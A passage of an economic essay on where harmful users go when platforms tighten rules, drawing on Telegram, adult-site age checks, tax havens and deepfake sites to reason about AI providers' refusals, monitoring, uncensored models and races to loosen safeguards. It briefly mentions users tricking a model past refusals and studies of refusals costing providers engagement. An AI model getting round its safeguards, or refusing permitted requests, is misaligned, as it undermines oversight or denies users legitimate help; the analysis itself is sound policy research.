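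Criminals discussed leaving Telegram, but few did. KELA's *Three Months After the Storm* (2024) followed five groups that had promised to leave. A ransomware gang called Bl00dy left in September and was back on a new Telegram channel a month later. Team ARXU, a group of politically motivated hackers, asked its followers to join it on Signal, another encrypted messenger. Three months later, its Signal link no longer worked and its Telegram channel was still gaining subscribers.

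KELA, a security company, counted the links that criminals shared. Between August and December 2024, they shared about 247,000 links to Telegram a month, and about 700 to Signal and Discord combined. But KELA collected these links from Telegram channels, so it would have missed groups that had left Telegram completely.

Check Point, another security company, used a broader sample that included underground forums and marketplaces. Yochai Corem, one of its executives, reports in The Hacker News (2026) that the closest rival had less than 6% as many invitation links as Telegram. Both companies sell services that monitor criminals online, so they have an interest in reporting that Telegram is still dangerous. Even so, their link counts make a mass move to any one rival unlikely.

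Marjanov and colleagues found that the number of active stolen-data channels in their sample fell sharply after Telegram changed its policy, and that the change was the strongest predictor of a channel's closure. Of 1,282 channels, 1,006 had closed by the end of the study in mid-2025. Most of the closed channels with membership records were largest in their final week, which suggests that Telegram banned them while they were still growing. Some of the trade may have moved to closed or paid channels that the researchers couldn't see.

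Sellers prepared for bans by creating backup channels and "gateway" channels that mainly link to their current channel, but they still lost much of their audience. One channel, given the pseudonym Aardvark Cloud in the study, had more than 2,000 members by January 2025 and kept growing until Telegram banned it in June. Its backup reached just under 700 members, about 20% of the original's peak, before Telegram banned that too.

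Criminals likely stayed on Telegram because of a network effect, in which a service is worth more to each user when more people use it. A person who sells stolen data needs buyers, and the buyers are on Telegram. One criminal group, AKULA, moved to the messenger SimpleX in early 2025 but returned because too few followers came with it, according to Tech Economy's *Telegram's record 43.5 million channels takedowns fail to stop cybercriminals*.

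Suppose a seller earns $1 a month from each of 5,000 followers, and only 20% of them would follow the seller to Signal. Moving would cost the seller $4,000 a month, so the seller will stay on Telegram unless Telegram's cooperation with the police raises the expected cost of an arrest by more than that. Even Aardvark Cloud's backup channel on Telegram itself, which followers could reach with a click, drew only a fifth of the old audience.

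Another difference, besides network effects, is that Telegram tightened its rules but stayed open, while the phone networks EncroChat and Sky closed. If Telegram had shut down, its criminal users would have had to move elsewhere. The phones had network effects too, since a trafficker needed partners on the same network, but a small group can agree to move together far more easily than thousands of strangers can.

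### Which case does an AI assistant resemble?

AI assistants have few network effects. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a contract gets the same answer whether or not their friends use it, and can switch to another assistant without persuading anyone else to. A saved history or long-term memory may make leaving inconvenient, and some role-play services let users share characters, but these are weaker reasons to stay than a Telegram audience of thousands. If a mainstream provider tightened its rules, or a law forced it to, we should expect harmful users to leave more readily than they left Telegram.

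The phone networks are therefore the closer comparison, but they were good substitutes for one another, as Sky offered much the same service as EncroChat. Uncensored AI models, by contrast, have often been worse than mainstream ones, a common complaint on the cybercrime forums that Dupont and colleagues studied. Better models may keep some harmful users at mainstream providers, much as Telegram's large audience keeps such users there.

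Quality is probably the less durable of these two advantages. An uncensored model that catches up with ChatGPT is useful to anyone who tries it, even if nobody else does, whereas people who switch to a better messenger may still have nobody to talk to on it.

Criminals can also move part of their activity without leaving a service. Corem reports that some keep their public channels on Telegram but briefly switch to other apps for sensitive one-to-one negotiations. This is easier with AI, since many people already use several assistants. A new safeguard on Claude could therefore move many harmful requests to an uncensored service while hardly changing the number of people who use Claude.

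## Where do users go when rules bind only some providers?

When a mainstream AI provider tightens its rules, the users it turns away can move to a laxer provider, find a way around the new rule, or give up. Nobody has good figures on how many do each. In other markets, though, governments have imposed rules that some companies obeyed and others ignored, which is close to an experiment. The best data on how users responded come from adult websites.

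### Age checks in the United States

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring adult websites to check that visitors were at least 18, using government ID or something comparable. Another 24 states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the world's largest adult site, responded by blocking everyone in most of these states, including adults. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, both owned by the same Czech company, ignored the laws and stayed open. After the block, a Pornhub user in Texas could go to a rival site, give up, or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another state or country.

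Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured all three responses in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* Their data cover about 555,000 computers and phones from 2022 to 2024 and come from Comscore, which rewards people for installing software that tracks their browsing. Comscore knows where its panellists live, so it records a Texan's visit to Pornhub as Texan even if a VPN hides the location. For each state that lost Pornhub, they compared the change in time spent on adult sites with the change over the same weeks in states that still had Pornhub.

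Of every 100 hours people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were at sites that never restricted access. The laws could affect only the other 50. About 30 of those stayed at the restricted sites, which the researchers attribute to VPNs, 10 moved to unrestricted sites, and 10 stopped.

The same results in minutes per device per week show where the remaining time was spent:

| Sites | Before the block | Four to eight weeks after | Change |
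|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | 1.40 | 0.64 | −54% |
| Other sites that restricted access | 0.99 | 0.77 | −22% |
| Sites that did not | 2.29 | 2.78 | +21% |
| All 25 sites | 4.68 | 4.19 | −10% |

The VPN estimate is the least certain, because Comscore doesn't record whether a panellist is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues counted all the time that remained at restricted sites as circumvention. This is reasonable for Pornhub, which let nobody in, although a few visitors may only have viewed the block notice. But more than half of the remaining time (0.77 of 1.41 minutes) was at other restricted sites, some of which admitted people who passed an age check, so an adult who showed identification as the law intended would count as having evaded it.

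Brown and colleagues expect few such cases because, they say, Pornhub accounted for the vast majority of time at restricted sites. Its share was 59% by their own figures. They also determined which sites were restricted partly by testing them in May 2026, more than a year after the browsing data end, so some may have been open to everyone during the study. If only the time at Pornhub involved VPNs, about 14 of the original 100 hours continued through VPNs, compared with 10 that moved to lax rivals. VPN use would still be the more common response, but by much less than three to one.

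These are also shares of hours, which can differ greatly from shares of people. Among devices that visited any adult site, the heaviest third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the lightest third 0.13 minutes. The heaviest third accounted for about 95% of the time, so the results mostly describe them. If every device in the lightest third had stopped visiting adult sites, total time would have fallen by less than 1%.

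The panel also doesn't record private browsing, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers, although Pornhub says 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. It includes only adults, whereas the laws are meant to protect children. Adults under 25 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but households with children cut back more than those without. The evidence on how teenagers responded is therefore mixed.

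In the browsing data on American adults, almost all the time displaced by age checks went to XVideos and XNXX, and the researchers found no meaningful shift to the 200,000 or so sites outside the top 25. These findings don't support the common criticism that age checks push people towards obscure sites with worse material. If AI users behave similarly, someone whom Claude refuses is more likely to try another well-known assistant with looser rules, such as Grok, than a small uncensored service.

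### Why search data give a different picture

Internet searches seem to show a much larger move to lax rivals. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that passed age-check laws with those in a weighted mix of states that did not. Three months after a law passed, searches were down 51% for the main site that complied, up 48.1% for the main site that did not, and up 23.6% for VPN services.

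The two percentages don't show what share of the users who left the compliant site went to its rival, because they are measured from different starting amounts. In the browsing data, time on Pornhub fell by 54% and time on XVideos rose by 33%, but Pornhub lost 0.76 minutes per device per week and XVideos gained only 0.32. Google's public data can't be converted into numbers of searches, because they give only a search's popularity on a scale from 0 to 100.

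VPNs distort the search data further, because Google uses internet addresses to work out where people are. Suppose that after the block, 30 people in Texas who search for Pornhub every day start connecting to a VPN server in California first. Google would record 30 fewer daily searches in Texas and 30 more in California, although all 30 people still visit the site. If California were one of the comparison states, the fall in Texas would look even larger.

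Searches for VPNs are a poor measure of VPN use too. A person may search for one once, install it, and use it for a year. Lang and colleagues acknowledged in a 2025 draft of their study that many people go straight to a website without searching for it.

The search study is still useful. It committed to a method in advance, reached similar results across 3,200 estimates, and found that searches for these sites had closely tracked estimated visits since 2020. It also concludes that total use probably fell. The two studies agree on the direction of each change, but the browsing data are much better evidence of how many hours went where.

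### Britain since July 2025

British law has required sites that carry pornography to use effective age checks since July 2025. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the law, found that the ten most popular pornography sites and most of the top 100 now have them. It found checks on around 90% of the busier sites among the most popular 200 or so, but on 25% or fewer of the least busy.

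Ofcom estimates that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began, while Brown and colleagues found an 8% drop in time spent on all adult sites. Ofcom's figure doesn't mean that a third of users gave up, because the traffic estimates miss people who connected to a VPN before they started browsing and count a person once for every site visited that day. If 100 people each visited three sites a day before the law and two afterwards, the total would fall by a third, from 300 to 200, without anyone stopping. People who dislike proving their age may well do it on one or two sites and abandon the rest.

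To see where visitors went, Ofcom tracked 58 sites that either introduced checks at the start and kept them or never had them. The number of visitors fell sharply at the sites with checks. It was broadly stable overall at the 17 sites without checks, but ten of these gained visitors, with increases of between 8% and 365%. The largest percentage gains were at sites that started with very little traffic. One site went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

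Users may move to sites without checks gradually. Ofcom reports that the number of top 100 sites with checks has fallen steadily since January 2026, as sites without them have become more popular. Brown and colleagues found stable effects after each block but measured them only up to eight weeks, and people may take longer than that to hear about a new site and get used to it.

Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14, and 8% of them visited a pornography site in a month. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests many were trying one site after another to find one they could get into. Five of the children had also visited such sites in a study before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old who had used only Pornhub went on to visit 25 different sites. Five children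 are far too few to generalise from, but their behaviour shows how a check on a popular site can lead a determined user to try more sites.

Most organisations that publish British figures have an interest in the result. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, said in October 2025 that Pornhub's British traffic had fallen by 77%. According to Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?*, Aylo blamed sites that ignore the law and played down VPNs, saying it had seen no matching rise in traffic from abroad. This explanation supports its demand that Ofcom act against competing sites. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, was sceptical and attributed part of the fall to VPNs and part to the law keeping children out, as intended.

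Aylo says its former visitors are "just going to other websites", but Ofcom estimates a fall across the whole market. The two are hard to reconcile unless VPNs and double counting explain nearly all of that fall. Ofcom enforces the law, though, so it has a reason to present it as a success. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that campaigns on the subject, surveyed 1,397 British pornography users for *Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn* (2026). The results support both accounts, since 45% said they had visited sites that break the rules and 47% said they had cut down. Some respondents could have done both. People may also exaggerate how much they have cut down, and some of the 45% may have used those sites before the law.

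There is some evidence that British users have moved to more extreme sites. Baker (2026), a campaigner who had warned that this would happen, quotes a paper that found that searches rose for some lesser-known sites with extreme or probably less moderated material. This finding differs from the American browsing data, but the same problems with using search data apply, and searches for a very small site can double without many people moving to it.

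### What happens when a rule covers more providers

Ofcom has been extending the checks to sites that ignored them. By July 2026 it had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of these had either introduced age checks or blocked British users. In September, Ofcom (2026) announced fines of £730,000 against another provider, whose site has now introduced checks. Each case removes a site that people could move to, though thousands of adult sites remain. Compliance can also slip at a site that already has checks. InternetUA's *У Британії розпочали розслідування щодо Pornhub через перевірку віку* (2026) reports that Ofcom began investigating that month whether a new system at Pornhub is effective enough. The system relies partly on signals from companies such as Apple that a user has already passed an age check.

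Rules can also spread without enforcement. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check software on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, which require it, and on more than 500 in New York, which does not. Other states' laws seem to cover most of the sites in New York, so their owners may have found it simpler to treat all users alike. But compliance was low among sites that describe themselves as mainly for adults.

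A private company can impose a rule on a single provider. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing card payments for MindGeek, now called Aylo, after allegations that its sites carried videos of people who had not consented. Overnight, MindGeek deleted every video from unverified sources, about 80% of the total. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues estimate that the company lost between 37% and 51% of its visits. Brown and colleagues cite their study as evidence that visitors moved to competing sites.

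When an AI model starts to refuse a request, the effect is closer to MindGeek deleting videos everywhere than to Pornhub blocking users in Texas. A VPN lets a Texan use Pornhub because the site is still open in other places, but it could not bring back the deleted videos. Similarly, if Claude refuses a request in every country, a user gains nothing by appearing to be in another one. The user can try to trick the model, but otherwise has to switch to another provider or give up.

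Displacement may therefore be greater for AI than for American adult sites. Of the 50 affected hours in the American study, 10 moved to lax rivals, 10 stopped and 30 continued through VPNs. If VPNs had not worked and those 30 hours had split evenly too, 25 hours would have moved to lax rivals instead of 10. The number might have been even higher, because people who bother to use a VPN are probably keener than average.

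### People with something to hide

Most people in these studies were adults doing something legal who found it a nuisance to show identification. They had little to fear if anyone found out how they avoided it. The results are therefore better evidence about ordinary AI users who dislike identity checks than about harmful users who want to avoid detection.

If harmful users are more determined, the same rule will change the mix of customers at lax providers. Suppose a mainstream AI provider introduces an identity check and 20% of the affected ordinary users move to a lax provider, about the same as the share of affected hours that moved in the American study. If 60% of the affected harmful users move, they are three times as likely to move as ordinary users. The 60% is invented, because it can't be estimated from studies of adult websites.

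Tax evaders are a closer comparison, since they hide from the authorities and risk fines or prison. In 2009 the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties that let foreign governments request information about bank accounts. Each treaty usually covered only two countries, so if a haven signed one with France, a French tax evader could move his money to another haven that had not.

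In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested whether tax evaders move their money to havens without treaties, using data on each country's deposits in each haven's banks. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits from that country fell by roughly a tenth compared with deposits that no treaty covered. Most of this money moved to havens that had no treaty with the owner's country instead of going home, so the total held in havens hardly changed and the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

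Even so, about nine-tenths of the money stayed where it was. One likely reason is that the treaties let a government ask only about people it already had grounds to suspect. Some of the owners may also have been paying their taxes.

Later rules were stronger and covered more countries. More than 100 countries have joined the Common Reporting Standard, which took effect from 2017 and requires banks to report on foreign customers every year without waiting for a request. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, found that the standard reduced deposits in tax havens by a little over a tenth. They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, which has not joined.

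Deposits alone understate what the wider rules achieved, because owners can start declaring an account without moving the money. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion fell to about a third of its former level in less than ten years. Wide coverage seems to have worked much better than a patchwork of treaties, even though it left a large gap. An AI rule would leave a different kind of gap. Tax evaders need banks, which governments can require to file reports, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't need any company that could report on them.

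### Markets that moved abroad

Sex advertising shows how quickly a market can move to countries with weaker rules. After Congress passed two laws in 2018 that exposed websites to liability for advertisements linked to sex trafficking, two large American platforms closed within about two weeks. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) summarises research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that advertisements and visitors at offshore sites rose significantly within months. The closures forced advertisers and customers to look for new sites at the same time, as customers of the encrypted phone networks had to do.

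The deepfake study followed people who were directly harming others by posting fake sexual images of them without their consent. MrDeepfakes, one of the main sites for this, shut down in 2025, around the time Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which created criminal penalties and required platforms to remove such images. The researchers measured activity on 4chan and two other websites over a year. One of the three grew rapidly from March, before MrDeepfakes closed, perhaps because users expected the new law, and the other two grew only after it closed.

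Over that year, the three sites recorded more posts and more contributor activity than MrDeepfakes had in its seven years. The shutdown and the law clearly did not stop the activity, but the figures don't show that they increased it. Growth this large is unlikely to have come only from former MrDeepfakes users. Image generators had also become better and easier to use, so the total might have risen just as much if MrDeepfakes had stayed open. The researchers do not attribute the migration solely to its closure.

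### Where companies choose to be

Companies can also avoid rules by moving, or because they are already based elsewhere. Choosing a location, provider or legal form to fall under weaker rules is called regulatory arbitrage. XVideos and XNXX could ignore American state laws partly because it was unclear whether a state could sue a Czech company. Pornhub blocked its users even though its owner is Canadian. Brown and colleagues suspect that it did so because it was more prominent, had already been through a scandal over child abuse material, and wanted to lead the industry's legal fight against the laws. Being based abroad seems to help most when a company is little known or has little reputation to protect.

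It also gives less protection than it may seem to. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX, and Britain applies its rules to any site with British users, wherever its owner is based. MindGeek changed its business overnight because of two card companies. App stores have similar power over AI services. Apple, for example, removed Maple AI from its Chinese store.

None of these studies covered AI companies, so they don't show how many AI hosts choose a country for its weak rules. Moving should be fairly easy for a small company that runs open-weight models, because it can download the models anywhere and rent computers in many countries. It would still need a way to collect payments, and customers who trust a company that their own courts can't reach.

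Some uncensored AI services may have no reason to leave the United States. In September 2026 a Republican congressman introduced a bill, the second of its kind in a few weeks, to stop American courts from helping enforce foreign laws against speech that the First Amendment protects. The bill could cover foreign age-check laws, according to XBIZ's *Second Bill Proposed to Shield US Sites From 'Foreign Censorship'* (2026). If such a bill passed and courts decided that it also protected an AI model's answers, an American company with no assets in Britain could ignore a British fine with little risk. British users who wanted fewer safeguards could then go to a provider in California as easily as to one in a small offshore state.

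## What kind of market does this competition produce?

Competition between providers that monitor their users and providers that promise not to could produce three kinds of market.

| Outcome | What the market looks like | When to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable segments | Large monitored providers serve most people, and small lax ones serve those who care most about privacy or refusals | Users want different things, and lax providers pay for little of the harm their customers do |
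| Unravelling | Ordinary users leave the lax service until mostly harmful users remain | The lax provider has to pay for harm and raises its price, or its reputation drives ordinary users away |
| General loosening | Large providers drop safeguards too, so as not to lose customers | Many ordinary users would switch to escape safeguards, and dropping them costs the provider little |

These outcomes can overlap, since a large provider might loosen its rules on erotica while tightening those on cyberattacks. The present market looks most like stable segments, because very few people in Zou's survey relied mainly on a small assistant. Whether the segments last depends largely on who pays for the harm.

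### How insurance customers sort themselves

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) explains how customers can end up in separate segments even though no seller can tell them apart. Suppose half of an insurer's customers have a 20% chance of losing $10,000 this year and the other half have a 5% chance. Economists call it pooling when the insurer sells them all full cover at the average cost of $1,250.

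A rival now offers a policy that covers only $8,000 of the loss, for $900. A low-risk customer who switches saves $350 and loses only $100 a year on average from the missing $2,000 of cover. A high-risk customer would save the same $350 but lose $400 on average, and so stays. The original insurer is left with high-risk customers, who cost it $2,000 each, and has to raise its price to $2,000. The cheaper policy then starts to attract high-risk customers too, so the rival cuts its cover further, until they would rather pay $2,000 for full cover. In this separating equilibrium, each group chooses a different policy, so an insurer can infer a customer's risk from that choice even though it can't observe the risk directly.

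Low-risk customers are the ones who lose from the sorting. They would gladly pay a little over $500 for full cover, but no insurer can offer it at that price because high-risk customers would buy it too.

Monitoring can sort AI users much as partial cover sorts insurance customers. Monitoring bothers most ordinary users a little, whereas a fraudster who fears arrest might pay a great deal to avoid it. An assistant that monitors its users should therefore keep most ordinary users and lose some harmful ones. The ordinary users give up some privacy only because harmful users exist.

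Rothschild and Stiglitz also found that such a market may have no stable outcome. If high-risk customers are rare, low-risk customers would rather subsidise them slightly than accept poor cover, so a rival can attract both groups with a single policy. Another rival can then draw away the low-risk customers as before. Harmful users are presumably a small minority of AI users, so the same instability could arise among AI providers, but only among those that, like insurers, bear the cost of harm.

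### How liability can drive out ordinary users

An invented example shows what happens when a lax provider does have to pay. Suppose 100 people can use a monitored assistant for free. Ninety-nine are ordinary users, and the most they would pay for an unmonitored one is spread evenly from $0 to $10 a month. The other is a harmful user who would pay up to $400. If he joins, he costs the unmonitored provider L dollars a month in fines or damages. The provider has no other costs and cannot tell who he is. Competition keeps its price equal to its average cost per customer.

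At a price P of $10 or less, the share of ordinary users who buy is 1 − P/10, so the number of customers is

1 + 99(1 − P/10) = 100 − 9.9P

The average cost is L divided by that number. Setting it equal to the price gives

P(100 − 9.9P) = L

which is a quadratic equation with the solutions

P = [100 ± √(10,000 − 39.6L)] / 19.8

If L is $100, the solutions are $1.13 and $8.98. The lower price is stable. If the provider charged $2, its average cost would be $1.25, and competition would push the price back down. The higher price is unstable because a small increase from $8.98 would drive away so many ordinary customers that the average cost would rise by more than the price.

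Another outcome is possible at the same L. If the price starts at $100, only the harmful user buys, so the average cost is $100. A rival could profitably undercut that price by charging $2, because it would collect about $160 from 80 customers and pay out $100. The $100 outcome would last only if no rival tried this, or if the service's reputation kept ordinary users away even at a low price.

As L rises, the mixed service loses ordinary customers slowly at first, then loses all the rest at once when L passes about $252. Above that level, the number under the square root is negative, so no price of $10 or less can cover the cost.

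| Cost of the harmful user (L) | Price | Ordinary customers | Harmful customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 99 | 1 |
| $100 | $1.13 | 88 | 1 |
| $250 | $4.55 | 54 | 1 |
| $300 | $300 | 0 | 1 |
| Over $400 | Service closes | 0 | 0 |

If L is $300, the provider could start by charging $3, which would cover its costs if all 100 people joined. But only about 70 people would pay $3, which raises the average cost to $4.27. More people leave at that price, and the average cost climbs to $5.19, $6.18, $7.72 and then $12.73, which is more than any ordinary user will pay. Only the harmful user remains, and pays the full $300.

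Liability drives out the 99 ordinary users and leaves only the harmful one, who does as much damage as before. His victims receive compensation, which matters, but the ordinary users go without free access, which would have been worth a total of $495 a month to them, more than the $300 of harm. The harmful user leaves only when L exceeds $400, and he may then find help elsewhere.

The result depends on the provider being unable to identify the harmful customer, and liability would give it a strong reason to try. If a check that cost $1 per customer kept him out and bothered nobody else, the provider could charge $1 and keep 89 ordinary customers.

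Most AI providers are now close to the top row of the table, since no court has yet ruled that a provider must pay for what its users did. Unravelling through prices therefore seems unlikely for now. It could still happen through reputation, if ordinary users started to feel that having an account with an uncensored service made them look suspicious.

### How refusals help weaker models compete

Strict moderation by the best models helps worse ones compete. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this with data from LMArena, the answer-comparison website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Like Zou, they fitted a discrete choice model, which describes how people choose between options. It covered both the decision to type a risky prompt and the choice of the better answer, given that either AI model might refuse.

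Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refused more often. Their refusals allowed lower-quality open-source models to compete for risky prompts, which made the market less concentrated. Kireyev and Vitorino conclude that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could increase concentration in favour of the proprietary models.

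As a hypothetical example, suppose 90 of every 100 prompts are safe and 10 are risky, and people prefer the proprietary model's answer 80% of the time when both models answer. If only the proprietary model refuses the risky prompts, and it wins just one of those 10, it wins 73% overall. It would win 80% if both models had to answer everything, and 80% of the answered prompts if both had to refuse all the risky ones. Either rule would remove the weaker model's advantage, which came from the difference between the two models' refusal policies.

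As with Pasch's study, votes between two answers on one screen are weak evidence of which provider people would choose. LMArena also shares conversations with researchers, so someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid it. Its risky prompts probably come more often from jokers, novelists and people testing the models than from harmful users. The study therefore provides more evidence about lawful evaders than about harmful users, and little about people who want privacy.

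### Is there a race to the bottom?

If users dislike refusals, each provider may feel pressure to loosen its safeguards before its rivals do. People usually describe this worry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Imagine two providers that share $20 million of profit a year. If one is lax and the other strict, $4 million moves from the strict one to the lax one. Being lax also costs a provider $2 million in lawsuits and lost goodwill. One provider's profit is then:

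| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Provider is strict | $10 million | $6 million |
| Provider is lax | $12 million | $8 million |

A provider earns $2 million more by being lax in either column, so both become lax and make $8 million each instead of $10 million. The table doesn't include harm to outsiders, so the providers would make the same choice whether fraud victims lost $1 million or $100 million.

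The game depends on the $4 million gain exceeding the $2 million cost. The gain is difficult to measure because a company can't ethically answer dangerous requests at random to see which users stay. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead used the fact that AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer another that is almost identical. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in the two cases, using logs from 15 models.

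The logs gave 19 combinations of a model and a set of conversations, 13 of which allowed a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and almost zero for GPT-4.1 mini, a later model. On one set of risky prompts, GPT-3.5 users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the refused request.

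These figures concern people who abandoned a conversation rather than a provider. Someone who gives up on a refused request may return an hour later with a different one. The models are also old. The study makes it likely that refusals hurt a provider somewhat, but not that refusing less would win it a large share of a rival's customers. A provider can also limit this damage without answering harmful requests, since Zheng and colleagues found that users react much better to general information than to a flat refusal.

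### What could stop the race

The dilemma would end if lawsuits, regulators or business partners raised the cost of being lax from $2 million to, say, $5 million. A lax provider would then earn $9 million against a strict rival and $5 million against a lax one, less than a strict provider would earn in either case.

Adverse selection could raise the cost of loosening monitoring for a provider that does so alone. The only lax provider in a market attracts harmful users from everywhere, along with the attention of journalists and regulators. Suppose this costs it $5 million, while two lax providers would share the harmful users and scrutiny at a cost of $2 million each. If its rival is strict, a provider would then earn $10 million by staying strict and $9 million by loosening. If its rival has loosened, the provider would earn $8 million by loosening too and $6 million by staying strict.

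Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and races to develop new capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a policy that credibly assures each provider that the other will stay strict is enough to keep both strict, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would still cheat.

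Large providers also compete with each other year after year. In the original table, a provider that loosens first gains $2 million in the first year, but once its rival follows, it earns $2 million a year less than if both had stayed strict, so loosening is a bad idea for any company that expects to be around for long. But this restraint works only among a few companies that watch one another. A small company that hosts uncensored models can loosen without provoking OpenAI into doing the same.

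Inspection can change the outcome too. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled companies racing to develop a new AI capability, where a company that skips safety work is faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Suppose skipping safety doubles a company's speed and carries a 60% risk of disaster. Two unsafe companies would then earn on average 80% of what two safe ones would. Under the model's payoffs, both companies would still skip safety, because a lone safe company loses the race. If a regulator caught and stopped half of the unsafe companies, each company would earn more by being safe, whatever the other did.

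That model is about developing AI, not monitoring its users, but its point about detection applies here too. A regulator would struggle to find out what the customers of a no-log service had done. It could more easily test whether the service refuses harmful requests by sending some, as Certo's staff did with Venice.ai.

### When business customers pay for safety

Some customers want stricter models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells access to several competing companies. A travel agency, for example, might use a chatbot to answer questions about bookings. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency faces fines or damage to its reputation, so it will spend money to make the chatbot safer or pay the provider to do so.

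In the model, the provider decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. If doubling the training halves the cost of accidents, the total amount of training that a company wants is

√(bA/λ)

Here b is how much accidents cost the company, A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of training. The provider's training counts towards this total, so a company adds less when the provider has done more.

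Competition increases A, because a company with lower costs can take sales from its rivals. With four companies whose products are fairly similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), A is twice the value that would maximise their joint profit. They therefore choose about 41% more safety training than if they coordinated. The provider may still do too little, because its customers keep part of the benefit when they negotiate the fee.

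This result does not show that more competitors mean more safety. Under the same formula, going from two companies to four reduces how much training each wants by about an eighth, because each sells less and so gains less from every accident it avoids. The provider's training may make up the difference if it has enough customers.

Tsoy counts only harms that companies pay for, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. If accidents cost the company nothing, b is zero and so is the amount of training it wants. A company whose consumer chatbot is used to defraud strangers is in this position unless a court or business partner makes it pay. The model also has only one provider, so it can't show whether a strict provider would withstand competition from a lax one.

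It helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell to businesses, have reason to keep safeguards that some individual users dislike. It may also explain why abliteration.ai sells companies its uncensored model along with tools to restrict it. A bank, for example, wants its security team to be able to use the model freely, but it also wants to limit what the model says to customers.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from an open model

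In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the exercises used in later training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

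Moonshot gave up a lead over a direct competitor when it cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%. But K3.1 Pro kept nearly everything that ordinary programmers want. It scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5.

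Moonshot was also under pressure from governments. The week before, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware, and in July the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. NIST, the American standards agency, had also reported that the safeguards on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests by British and American government evaluators. Moonshot may have acted out of conviction, to please regulators or both. Whatever the reason, it chose to be stricter than a rival when the lost capability mattered to few of its customers.

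Harmful users were still better off after the release. The best Moonshot model they could download now solved 81% of the same hacking tasks, up from 33.3% with K3. Although the company released a more restricted model than it could have, the market as a whole moved towards greater capability.

Removing training data suits an open-weight model better than teaching it to refuse. Users can strip out refusals fairly easily, but they would have to train the model again to add knowledge it never learned. But security teams lose the same knowledge as intruders.

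A company that keeps its weights private can choose its customers. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity at the time, to a small number of enterprises in a programme for finding and fixing software flaws, according to Fortune (2026). This resembles the separate policies in the insurance market, except that Anthropic sorts its customers by vetting them instead of relying on their choices. Moonshot can't do this with K3.1 Pro, because anyone can download it.

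### How payment firms pass costs back

A lax provider may never face a lawsuit, but it needs other companies to process its payments, distribute its app and rent it computers, and any of them can refuse to do business with it. The best-documented AI case is Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and use them to make pictures and videos.

Civitai (2025) says that payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose their services. The site tried to compromise by banning several kinds of sexual content, as well as self-harm and pictures of guns pointed at people (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). The card processor still left on 22 May, a day earlier than planned, and Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) explains that the site remained outside the processors' "comfort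 zone". That month Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people, which it attributed partly to payment processors and partly to new laws. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* calls the site a critical resource for people who made sexual images of others without their consent.

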